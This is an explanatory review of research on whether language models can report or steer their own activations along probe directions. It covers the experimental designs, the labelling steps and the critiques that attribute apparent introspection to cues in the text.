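# Can language models report or change their activations along probe directions, and is that introspection?

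## Background: activations, probe directions and the question of introspection

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text at every stage of processing. These lists are its activations. Researchers can record them and can often tell from them, for example, whether a sentence describes a kind act or a cruel one. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether a model can itself report its activations, or change them on request, by showing it scores computed from them.

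Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They chose a direction in the space of activations, labelled sentences by how far the activations lay along it, and put the labelled sentences in the prompt. They then gave the model one of three tasks: label a new sentence (the reporting task), write a sentence whose activations would get a given label (free-text control), or shift its activations toward a label while the experimenters dictated the words (fixed-text control). The models succeeded at all three to some degree, and Ji-An and colleagues called this metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive processes. Two groups replied that the models may have needed only the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argued this mainly about reporting in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, and Aoki,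 Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argued it about control in *In-Context Neurofeedback*.

In everyday use, introspection means awareness of one's own thoughts, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes how hard it is to define more precisely. As a working definition, a model introspects on its activations when its report about them is accurate because of those activations, by a route that someone who only reads the text does not have. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention. Experimenters therefore need to know the right answer independently, and they can get it from recorded activations.

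### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Each layer of the model then adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The activations in the experiments on probe directions are the values of the residual stream, one vector per token per layer.

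Each layer has two parts. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some normalisation steps, as Ji-An and colleagues do, the layer computes

$$h_i^{(l)\prime} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{a} \mathrm{ATTN}^{(a)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)};\, \{h_j^{(l-1)}\}_{j \le i}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)\prime} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h_i^{(l)\prime}\big)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Only the attention heads, indexed by $a$, move information between tokens. Token $i$ receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

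An attention head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, from each token's residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then applies a linear map to that average and adds the result to the current token's stream. The model keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains this cache in plain terms.

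Above the first layer, keys and values come from the earlier tokens' activations, which by then hold much more than the words themselves. When a model has read a sentence and must write a score for it, the heads at the score's position can use the activations that the sentence produced. This gives introspection a possible route, but a limited one. A head receives earlier activations only through its keys and values, as *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, so anything that no head's key or value picks up is lost to later tokens. Information also travels only upward through the layers. A later token can use a sentence's layer 20 activations only from layer 21 on, for example, and no head reads the last layer's output, so a later token can use that output only through something correlated with it.

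Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model can use this route. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, and added a vector representing a concept, such as death or programming, to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange. They then removed the vector, kept the resulting keys and values, and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the stored keys and values could change its answer. When asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how such information could flow through the cache and quoted the abstract of an earlier introspection paper, those probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

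I would not carry this result over to ordinary sentences too quickly.

An injected vector is a large, artificial disturbance and a much stronger signal than an ordinary sentence's position along a chosen direction. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, so it seems to have had little ability to identify what the experimenters had done to it. Still, the experiment shows that information about earlier activations can affect a later answer when the text doesn't contain that information.

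### Directions and projections

An activation vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To pick a direction in that space is to pick another vector $w$ of the same length, and the projection of the activations $h$ onto it is the inner product

$$a = w \cdot h = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

A probe direction is a direction that researchers fix in advance and project activations onto. For example, with two entries instead of thousands, the activations $(3, 1)$ and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ give a projection of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. For a whole sentence, researchers average the activations over its tokens, project the average, and convert the result into a category such as 0 or 1, called the activation label.

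Any vector could serve as $w$. The experiments mostly use two kinds, and what a model could guess from the text depends a good deal on which kind is used.

Logistic regression starts from sentences that people have already sorted. Ji-An and colleagues used ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person scenarios marked as morally acceptable or not. In one pair of examples that Singh and colleagues quote, the speaker tells a crying baby that she is loved, or that she is hated. At each layer the method looks for the $w$ and the constant $b$ that make

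$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

fit the human labels as well as possible. The resulting direction has a known meaning, since the researchers chose the labels, but it follows that meaning imperfectly. The classifiers that Aoki and colleagues trained for sentiment, morality and truth reached a mean accuracy of 73.1% on test sentences. The sentences on which classifier and human label disagree are the informative ones. A model that goes by the morality of the text should get their activation labels wrong, and a model that goes by its own projection should get them right, unless some other feature of the text explains the classifier's error.

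Principal component analysis uses no labels. It takes the cloud of activation vectors that a set of sentences produces and finds the direction of unit length along which the projections vary most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h)$$

The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance. Later components are found the same way, each explaining a smaller share of the variance than the one before. The components Ji-An and colleagues tested ranged from the 1st to the 512th. They set aside 600 sentences for finding directions, and 600 averaged vectors can yield at most 599 components with any variance, so the differences between sentences that the 512th captures are among the smallest.

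Most of the components overlapped little or not at all with the morality direction, and Ji-An and colleagues took this to suggest that these components lack a clear meaning. That inference is weak, because a component unrelated to morality can still vary with the topic of a sentence or, as Singh and colleagues suggest, something as shallow as its length.

### Learning a task from the prompt

If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends on a new English word, a language model will usually continue with the French translation. This is in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues traced a simple form of it in small models to "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come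 next. Sorting unfamiliar sentences into two classes requires more than this kind of copying.

In the experiments on probe directions, the model sees example sentences with their activation labels, as many as 256 in the control tasks, and has to work out what separates the 1s from the 0s. The experiment depends on in-context learning, which also makes the results hard to interpret. If kind acts tend to get a 1, then "kind acts get a 1" fits the examples about as well as "sentences far along $w$ get a 1", and a capable model may learn either rule. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their set-up reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those in standard in-context learning. They say its advantage is that the experimenters know exactly which internal quantity the labels stand for.

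### Neurofeedback in people

The design comes from neurofeedback, a method in neuroscience. Researchers record a person's brain activity, reduce it to a single score and show the score to the person, who tries to move it. Often the person knows what to aim for. In *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback boosts heartbeat perception by modulating insula activation pattern*, participants attended to their heartbeat for ten seconds whenever the word "HEART" appeared, and then saw a number and a thermometer showing how they had done. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* distinguishes two abilities that such training may involve. Discrimination is perceiving the brain variable behind the score, and self-maintenance is changing that variable in the intended way. In language models, reporting activations roughly corresponds to discrimination, and controlling them to self-maintenance.

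*The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* (Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure for decoded neurofeedback, in which participants aren't told what pattern of brain activity they are meant to produce. In an initial session, people do a task in a brain scanner, and the researchers train a classifier to recognise the pattern of activity that interests them. In later sessions, the researchers ask participants to change their brain activity so as to make a disc on the screen as large as possible, without telling them what the disc measures. After each six-second attempt, the classifier computes how likely it is that their activity matched the target pattern. The size of the disc and a payment of up to 300 yen both increase with that likelihood.

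People can succeed at this. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) trained ten participants for two days to produce brain patterns associated with high confidence in a visual judgement, and for another two days to produce patterns associated with low confidence. Reported confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases, while accuracy did not change. Asked which training had come first, five participants answered correctly and four incorrectly. The sample was small, and the researchers had screened out some people whose confidence the classifier decoded poorly.

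These participants changed a measured state of their own brains and could not tell what it was, so changing a score does not by itself amount to self-knowledge, even in humans. How they did it is still unclear, though reinforcement learning is one plausible mechanism. The language-model version of the task is easier in one respect, because the models Ji-An and colleagues tested saw a long list of labeled sentences, while a participant in decoded neurofeedback has only the disc to go on.

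### Two explanations for a correct label

Suppose a model is given a hundred labelled sentences and then labels a new one correctly. It may have used its own internal state. In that case, the new sentence produced activations with a certain projection onto the probe direction, attention carried information about that projection to the label's position, and the label depends on it. Or the model may have used the text. The sentences marked 1 described decent behaviour, so it sorted the new sentence by the same rule. Another model or a person could do the same from the same prompt. Moral tone is here an input cue, a property of the visible text from which the label can be guessed. Topic or length could also be input cues.

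The same two explanations apply to control. Aoki and colleagues call them the metacognitive mechanism and the trivial mechanism. Under the trivial mechanism, a model that has to imitate label 1 writes a kind sentence, and that sentence moves its activations to the kind side of the probe direction.

Everything a transformer does runs through its activations, including sorting sentences by moral tone, so their involvement doesn't show that a model is introspecting. Because the weights are fixed, the activations follow from the text, and anyone with a copy of the model could compute the projection exactly from the same prompt. The useful comparison is therefore with an observer who has the text but cannot look inside the model. Philosophers call an advantage over that observer privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that outsiders lack. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger,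 which you can feel directly but others have to infer from your face or what you tell them. For introspection, Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, meaning processing that represents something about the model's own representations rather than merely using them.

Experiments that don't use probe directions have produced evidence both for and against introspection. Aoki and colleagues describe a test in which Song and colleagues asked a model to judge its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Whatever the real setting, the model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence. A different model given the same text could infer the temperature just as well. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues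 trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information that wasn't in the records.

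## How activation labels are made and shown to a model

Whether a model could guess an activation label from the text depends on how the experimenters computed the label and what else they put in the prompt. Ji-An and colleagues reduce each sentence to a single digit in a few steps, without judging what the sentence means.

### From a sentence to a digit

The researchers choose one layer $l$ of the model and one direction $w^l$ at that layer. They run a sentence $x_i$ through the model and record the activations $h_{i,t}^l$ at each of its $T$ tokens. They average these vectors, take the inner product of the average with the direction, and compare the result with a threshold $\theta^l$:

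$$\bar h_i^l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,t}^l, \qquad a_i^l = (w^l)^\top \bar h_i^l, \qquad y_i^l = \mathcal{H}(a_i^l - \theta^l)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Heaviside step function, which gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The threshold is the median projection, so about half of the sentences get each label.

In a toy model whose activations have only three entries, a two-token sentence might have the token vectors $(1.0, 0, 1.2)$ and $(0.6, -0.4, 1.0)$, which average to $(0.8, -0.2, 1.1)$. The projection of this average onto the direction $(0.5, 0.5, -0.2)$ is $0.40 - 0.10 - 0.22 = 0.08$. If the median is 0.02, the label is 1 because the projection is above the median.

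Projecting each token first and then averaging would give the same number. The two tokens project to 0.26 and −0.10, so one lies above the median and the other below it. The label doesn't record these token values, and it doesn't distinguish a sentence just above the median from one far above it.

Splitting at the median changes what a label from the logistic-regression direction means, because the split can differ from the classifier's own threshold, where both classes get equal probability. If the classifier puts 60% of the sentences on the acceptable side, a sixth of those still fall below the median and get a 0. Label 1 therefore marks the half of the sentences furthest along the direction, which may not be the same set that the classifier labels acceptable.

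Singh and colleagues, who repeated the reporting experiment, describe this step as clustering the projections into two bins. The clusters can differ in size, which is presumably why Singh and colleagues compare accuracy with the score from always guessing the more common label. With a median split, that score is about 50%.

Ji-An and colleagues also tried labels from 1 to 8, splitting the scale at zero instead of at the median. Negative projections get labels 1 to 4 and the rest get 5 to 8, with quantiles within each half setting the remaining boundaries. The toy sentence would get a label from 5 to 8. The finer labels carry up to three bits of information per example instead of one, but the results were similar.

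### Sentences, models and directions

Ji-An and colleagues sampled 1,200 sentences from the commonsense part of ETHICS, the dataset of acceptable and unacceptable acts. They used 600 to find directions and kept the other 600 for the tasks. This split matters most for the regression direction, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can match the human labels almost perfectly on the 600 sentences used to fit it. Informative disagreements between the classifier and the labels therefore appear mainly on new sentences.

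Ji-An and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1, 3 and 7 billion. All seven had extra training to follow instructions in a chat. They say they chose such models because these may perform the tasks better, and because the activations of a model in the role of assistant matter more for safety in practical use.

At each layer, the study used one regression direction and seven principal components (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 32nd, 128th and 512th). The control tasks used five layers, spaced evenly from the first to the last, and nine prompt lengths (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 examples). That makes 360 combinations per model, each run 100 times with randomly sampled sentences. The runs without examples serve as a baseline, since their prompts don't show what 0 and 1 stand for.

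All labels in one prompt come from the same direction, $w$, at the same layer. The labels do not uniquely determine $w$, although Ji-An and colleagues write that a capable model can infer it from them. Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. With 256 labelled sentences, adding to $w$ any vector at right angles to all 256 averaged activation vectors leaves every label in the prompt unchanged, and such vectors form a space of at least 3,840 dimensions. The new direction may, however, give a different label to a sentence outside the prompt.

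A model needs a prior preference among the directions that fit the labels, whether it works from its activations or from the text. Directions that follow a familiar distinction, or along which sentences differ a lot, should be the easiest to find either way. The models reported the regression direction and the early components best, but this pattern alone doesn't favour introspection.

### The prompt and the three tasks

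Each experiment is one long chat transcript that opens with a system message. The message tells the model that each reply will carry a score of 0 or 1, described as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", and asks it to work out how the score is calculated. The message does not mention any layer, direction or moral quality.

In each of the examples that follow, the user writes "Say something", and the assistant's turn contains a sentence from the dataset followed by its label. Ji-An and colleagues chose this neutral request because a more specific one, such as a request for something immoral, could reveal the direction.

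The model wrote none of these sentences. The experimenters put them into the assistant's turns, which is called prefilling, and the simplified transcripts in the paper by Aoki and colleagues mark them as prefilled. The system message is therefore wrong about "speaking". This doesn't affect the activations, because a transformer processes a token the same way whether it generated or received it. But it weakens the comparison with human neurofeedback, where the score measures what the participant has just tried to do, because the example scores here measure responses to sentences that someone else picked.

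In the reporting task, the transcript ends with a new sentence and stops just before its label. The model doesn't actually write an answer. The researchers read off the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens, and take the difference

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(1) - \mathrm{logit}(0)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the report counts as 1, and otherwise as 0. The model therefore gets a 0 or a 1 even when it would otherwise have output "I can't tell". This method also saves computing time. The logits at any label depend only on the text before it, so a single pass through a long transcript can supply a prediction for every sentence. Early mistakes don't affect later predictions, because the transcript always shows the true label.

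For the control tasks, the system message describes a classification task followed by an imitation task. After the examples, the user tells the model to "imitate the behavior of label" 0 or 1 in its reply, without copying an example. In free-text control, the model writes the reply. In fixed-text control, the experimenters instead insert a sentence drawn at random from the dataset. In both cases, they record the activations over that sentence and project them onto the direction. The model makes one attempt and isn't shown a score.

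This instruction calls for a reply that behaves like the examples with a certain label, not for a change in the model's activations. In the free-text task, the natural way to comply is therefore the trivial mechanism of writing a sentence that resembles those examples.

To measure control, Ji-An and colleagues compare the projections under the two instructions. They use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means in units of the spread within each group:

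$$d = \frac{\bar a_{1} - \bar a_{0}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the mean projections when the model has to imitate label 1 and label 0, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is their pooled standard deviation. If the means are 0.10 and 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.06, then $d = 1$. A positive $d$ means the projections moved in the direction the labels indicated.

### Swapping the digits

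A model may respond to the digits themselves. It has read a great deal of text in which a 1 means "yes" or "correct" and a 0 means failure, so an instruction to imitate label 1 might shift its activations even if it had learned nothing from the examples. To control for this, Ji-An and colleagues swap the labels between the two groups of sentences, those on one side of the median (A) and those on the other (B):

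| Label of group A | Label of group B | Label to imitate | Group the model should imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |

Suppose that imitating group B raises the projection by 0.3 and imitating group A lowers it by 0.3. Suppose also that the digit 1 by itself adds 0.1 and the digit 0 subtracts 0.1. The four rows then give −0.4, +0.4, +0.2 and −0.2. Group B averages +0.3 and group A averages −0.3, so the effect of the digits cancels out. The first two rows alone would give a difference between the groups of 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the model responded only to the digits, both groups would average zero.

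Because of the swap, it also doesn't matter which end of a direction is labeled 1. A principal component has no natural sign, since $-w$ captures as much variance as $w$. The coding is a convention even for morality. The original ETHICS labels use 1 for unacceptable acts, and Aoki and colleagues reversed them for their experiments.

However, counterbalancing does not remove input cues. If group B consists mostly of sentences about kind acts, swapping the digits doesn't change that, and a model that has to imitate group B can write about a kind act whichever digit the prompt uses. The design shows that a model has learned which sentences belong together, but not whether it grouped them by their activations or by their content.

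The swap is less necessary in the reporting task, because a model that always favours the digit 1 will be right on only about half of the sentences when the labels are balanced.

### Does a label describe the sentence alone or the sentence in its prompt?

A sentence produces different activations after a hundred labelled examples than it does alone, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Ji-An and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which of these activations their labels describe. Their notation ties a sentence's activations to a particular prompt, and their diagram shows labels returning to the model turn by turn, which suggests that they measured each sentence within the prompt. But they also refer to the activations "elicited by that sentence" and describe the examples as dataset sentences paired with labels, which could mean they measured each sentence alone.

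Measuring each sentence alone fits the design better. To counterbalance the prompts, the researchers must sort the sentences into two groups before assigning any digits, which is hard if a sentence's group can change with the examples before it. Singh and colleagues also describe the labels as coming from one run of the model and the prediction task as "a fresh run, with new inputs".

If the labels describe the sentence alone, a model with perfect access to its current activations would still get some of them wrong. Suppose the examples in the prompt shift the toy sentence's average from $(0.8, -0.2, 1.1)$ to $(0.7, -0.2, 1.2)$. The projection falls to $0.35 - 0.10 - 0.24 = 0.01$, just below the median of 0.02, but the label is still 1. To answer correctly, the model would need to know how it responds to the sentence without those examples. That is closer to predicting its own reactions than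 to noticing its current state. Such labels also suit a text-based strategy well, because for a given model and direction they depend only on the sentence.

If the researchers measured each sentence where it appears in the prompt, the toy sentence would get a 0 in this prompt and could get a 1 in another. A rule based only on the sentence would miss these label changes, so they would make a useful test of privileged access. An observer with the whole prompt could still try to predict them, but would need to know how the earlier examples shift this model's activations. The test would focus on sentences near the median, where a small shift is enough to flip the label.

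The ambiguity matters less for the control tasks, where the researchers have to measure the last sentence within its prompt to see how the instruction affects it. If a long prompt shifts the projections equally under both instructions, the shift cancels out in the difference between the means.

### Changes in the conference version

The official NeurIPS 2025 record of the paper by Ji-An and colleagues lists the first author as Ji-An Li, so some later papers cite it as "Li et al.". The conference version keeps the design and moves the definition of the labels into the main text. It also reports that the results hold on three more datasets, one of true and false statements, one about happiness and sadness, and one about sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user's beliefs over the truth.

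The larger change is in the argument. An earlier version did not claim that the method reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those in standard in-context learning, but the conference version distinguishes the method more sharply from ordinary in-context learning. It argues that the labels in ordinary in-context learning come from outside the model, and researchers can't be certain which internal states they relate to. In this method, it argues, the labels come from the model's own activations, so models "cannot resort to spurious template matching of training data" and must rely on mechanisms that can monitor those internal states.

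The first half of that argument is reasonable, since a model is unlikely to have seen labels computed from its own activations during training. But the second half doesn't follow, because a model can learn a rule about the text from the examples in the prompt, even if it never saw that rule in training. Singh and colleagues object on these grounds that a model may still be able to recover activation-derived labels from the input. The extra datasets don't resolve this objection, because each was built around a property that a reader can often judge from the sentence, such as whether a statement is true or a situation is happy.

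## Reporting the label of a new sentence, and whether the text gives it away

The models reported labels more accurately when the prompt contained more labelled examples. Ji-An and colleagues give the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B, whose improvement on new sentences depended on which direction was used to label them. Accuracy for the regression direction, which roughly follows human moral judgements, climbed quickly, levelled off and stayed above the accuracy for principal components. Among the components, accuracy was higher for early ones than for late ones. Ji-An and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves averaged over layers, and their argument relies more on the order of the curves than on particular values.

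They attribute the order to two things, whether a direction has a recognisable meaning and how much the activations vary along it. These don't explain everything, because accuracy on a given component also differed from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The component's overlap with the moral direction didn't explain these differences either. They may arise because the 4th component at layer 8 and the 4th component at layer 24 vary with quite different properties of a sentence.

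Ji-An and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which they call an ideal observer, on the activations themselves to find out how much better a model could have done. Each label records whether a projection of the activations is above a threshold, so a linear classifier with full access to the activations has enough information to reproduce the labels. It scored much higher than the language models did. They conclude from this gap that a model can report only some of its activations. The directions it can report span what they call a "metacognitively reportable space", which has far fewer dimensions than the space of activations.

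But a model can fall short of the ideal observer because it lacks access to the projection, or because it has access but fails to work out from the examples which direction the labels follow. A later study by three of the same researchers suggests that the second problem explains much of the shortfall.

### Why late components are hard to learn

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the reporting task on eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They also tested one of the eight, Qwen3 4B, on five datasets, including film reviews and sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. As in the earlier results, the models learned labels from the regression direction and from components 1, 2, 4 and 8 much better and faster than labels from components 32, 128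 and 512, which stayed hard to learn even with many examples.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to each model's final-layer activations. Prototype learning matched best. It keeps an average activation vector for each label (0 or 1) and gives a new sentence the label of the nearer average. Some of the other rules, which adjust a linear classifier after each example, could reach higher accuracy than the language models from the same activations. So the models seem to learn in a fairly crude way, which explains some of their distance from the ideal observer.

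A short calculation shows why a prototype learner would do badly on late components. Suppose the components vary independently, each following a normal distribution, and component $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$. The labels depend only on whether component $k$ is positive, and the learner sees $n$ examples, half with each label. The two class averages then differ along component $k$, which helps. They also differ slightly along every other component, by chance, because each average covers a limited number of sentences. Comparing the squared size of the useful part with that of the chance part gives

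$$R = \frac{2n}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_{j \neq k}\lambda_j^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{R}$$

The formula squares the variance, so a component with a tenth of the variance needs a hundred times as many examples. The table gives the accuracies calculated from the formula for a component whose squared variance is 1% of the sum in the denominator, and for another with a tenth of the first component's variance.

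| Labelled examples | Larger component | Component with a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68% | 52% |
| 256 | 79% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 58% |

Real activations are less regular than this calculation assumes, and the models also change their activations as the examples accumulate. Xiong and colleagues found that for the easy directions, the two classes moved apart in the final layer as the prompt went on, while for the late components they hardly separated. Still, the calculation gets the order of the components right without any self-monitoring. Under prototype learning, the "reportable space" also has no fixed size, because more examples make more components reportable, so its size depends as much on the length of the prompt as on the model.

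The regression direction beat even the first component, which needs a further explanation. The obvious one is that the model already has a concept of right and wrong. Once a few examples show that the labels have to do with morality, it no longer needs to estimate a direction from scratch. This would also explain the fast rise and the plateau, because moral judgement gets most of these labels right and can't get the rest right even with more examples. Ji-An and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that only the labels computed from activations are "internally accessible" to the model, whereas the human labels in the dataset are external. That is true of the labels themselves, but the model doesn't need the dataset's label for a sentence if it can judge the sentence itself.

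### What averaged word embeddings give away

Singh and colleagues tested how much of the models' success someone could match without access to the deeper activations. They did this for the labels that come from principal components, using Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. For each sentence, they averaged the embeddings at layer 0, before any attention head has moved information between tokens. A word's vector at this layer is the same whatever surrounds it, and averaging discards word order, so "the nurse thanked the man" and "the man thanked the nurse" give the same result.

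They drew 500 sentences at a time, trained linear classifiers on 100, 200, 300 or 400 of them, and tested the classifiers on the rest. The target was the label a sentence gets from the first principal component at some deeper layer. They repeated this for every layer's labels and averaged the results. The classifiers typically did as well as or better than the language models had done in context. In additional runs in an appendix, the embeddings predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues describe the results for other components as similar.

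It may seem odd that a bag of words can predict something measured deep inside the model. But the residual stream is a running sum that starts from the embedding, so the projection of a sentence's average activations at layer $l$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot \bar h^{(l)} = w \cdot \bar h^{(0)} + w \cdot \sum_{m=1}^{l} \bar u^{(m)}$$

Here $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the averaged embedding and $\bar u^{(m)}$ is what layer $m$ adds, averaged over the sentence. The first part is exactly a linear function of the averaged embedding, which is the kind of function these classifiers learn. They can predict the second part only to the extent that it correlates with the choice of words. The first few layers have added little, so the labels there should be very easy to predict from the embeddings.

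This makes averaging over layers a weakness of the comparison. A classifier that is nearly perfect on early layers and mediocre on late ones could have the same average as a language model that does about equally well on all of them. If the language model were ahead on the late layers, where the label depends most on what the model did with the sentence, the averages would not show it. Separate results for each layer would be more informative.

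Even so, the result contradicts Ji-An and colleagues' claim that accurate prediction "requires the model to internally monitor the neural activations" behind the labels. At least for the first component, a classifier without those activations predicts the labels just as accurately.

Whether the language models did without them is a separate question. Singh and colleagues say the classifiers show that the reported results don't require privileged access, but leave open whether some other version of the task could require it. There are two reasons to be at least this cautious.

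One problem is that the comparison changes the learner along with the information. Training a linear classifier on 400 sentences is an efficient way to find a linear rule, while in-context learning is inefficient, judging by the ideal observer and the six learning rules. The classifier could therefore match the model's score even with poorer information. A cleaner test would give the same transcript, including the labels, to a different language model of similar ability, which would also have to learn in context but would have no access to the first model's activations. If it predicted the labels equally well, self-access would explain little of the first model's performance. Singh and colleagues don't report such a comparison for this task.

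The other reason is that the embedding classifier and the language model can be equally accurate but get different sentences right. Say each gets 80 out of 100 sentences right. If they rely on the same cues, they may miss the same 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the language model will get about 16 of the classifier's 20 misses right, so it must be using something that the averaged embeddings lack. The published comparison gives only overall accuracies, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

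Even if the language model got those 16 right, that wouldn't be enough to show introspection, because the model could beat a bag-of-words classifier just by understanding the sentence. A bag-of-words classifier can't tell what a negation applies to or who did what to whom, and it misses most irony. The comparison is therefore informative mainly when the classifier does as well as the model, which shows that the task doesn't need self-access.

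### Labels from an arbitrary direction

For the regression direction, Singh and colleagues instead tried to keep the text from giving away the label. They took 900 sentences from the same moral dataset and randomly shuffled the human labels, so that a sentence about feeding a neighbour's cat was as likely to be labelled as wrongdoing as one about stealing it. Then they trained the logistic regression on the shuffled labels. This produces a definite direction in activation space, but any connection it has to morality is accidental.

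As before, they then projected new sentences onto the direction, sorted the projections into two clusters, and showed the model between 0 and 499 labelled examples before asking it to label other sentences. They ran this 100 times with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 50 times with the 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was well above chance when the probe was trained on the original moral labels, but fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer, when the probe was trained on the shuffled ones.

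The shuffled labels are used only to produce the direction and never appear in the prompt. The labels in the prompt come from projecting the model's activations for new sentences onto that direction. They follow a fixed rule that someone with the activations and the direction could apply without error, so the test can be passed, unlike a test on random labels. If models had a general ability to read their own projections and learn which one a label refers to, they should succeed here too, but they mostly don't.

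Singh and colleagues justify the control with an argument from information theory. A predictor that sees only the input $x$ can't extract more about a label $y$ than the mutual information $I(x;y)$, the amount by which knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. Shuffling, they say, produces a label $\tilde y$ with $I(x;\tilde y) \approx 0$, so the input becomes useless. That holds for the shuffled labels used to train the probe. It can't literally hold for the labels in the prompt. The text fixes the activations and so the label, which means that for the new sentences

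$$I(x;\tilde y) = H(\tilde y)$$

where $H(\tilde y)$ is the whole uncertainty about the label, about one bit if the two clusters are equally large. The text contains everything needed in principle. What the control can make difficult is getting it out of the text without running the model.

The claim that the text is no help here can be tested. Singh and colleagues could train their embedding classifier on the labels from the shuffled-label direction. If it scored no better than the baseline, the text would be of little use to a simple learner. They report this classifier's results only for the labels from principal components.

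#### Could low variance explain the failure?

The larger problem is that a direction without meaning may also have little variance, and models are bad at low-variance directions anyway. Singh and colleagues don't report how much the activations vary along the shuffled-label direction, but the way logistic regression works gives some idea.

In a simple case, there are just two components, with variances of 100 and 1. Random labels are equally unrelated to both, so a classifier that can use any weights will rely on both about equally to fit them. Since the second component varies a tenth as widely, it needs a weight ten times as large. The direction is therefore roughly $(0.1, 1)$, and after scaling to unit length, the variance along it is about 2, close to the minimum of 1. With hundreds of components, most of the direction's length likewise ends up in components along which sentences barely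 differ.

Researchers often add a penalty on large weights. A heavy penalty reverses the outcome, because it keeps the classifier from putting large weights on small components. The direction is then closer to $(10, 1)$, and the variance along it is about 99. The published set-up doesn't specify the penalty, but the result suggests that it was light. Under a heavy penalty, the labels would have followed the first few components, which the models can report.

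If that is right, the shuffled-label direction resembles a late principal component, and Xiong and colleagues have shown across eight models that labels from late components are hard to learn. The drop in accuracy would then reflect a known limit on in-context learning and be only weak evidence about whether the model has access to the projection.

The task may be hard for any learner with so few examples, even one given the activations directly. If the label depended equally on 900 components (one for each sentence used to fit the probe), and these had already been rescaled to equal variance, a learner that compares class averages would get about 58% right with 100 examples and about 66% with 400. Without the rescaling, it would do worse. The right comparison would be the ideal observer of Ji-An and colleagues, trained on as many examples as the prompt contains, but Singh and colleagues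 don't report one for these labels. Without it, a score near the baseline could mean either that the model can't access its projection or that a few hundred examples are too few for any learner.

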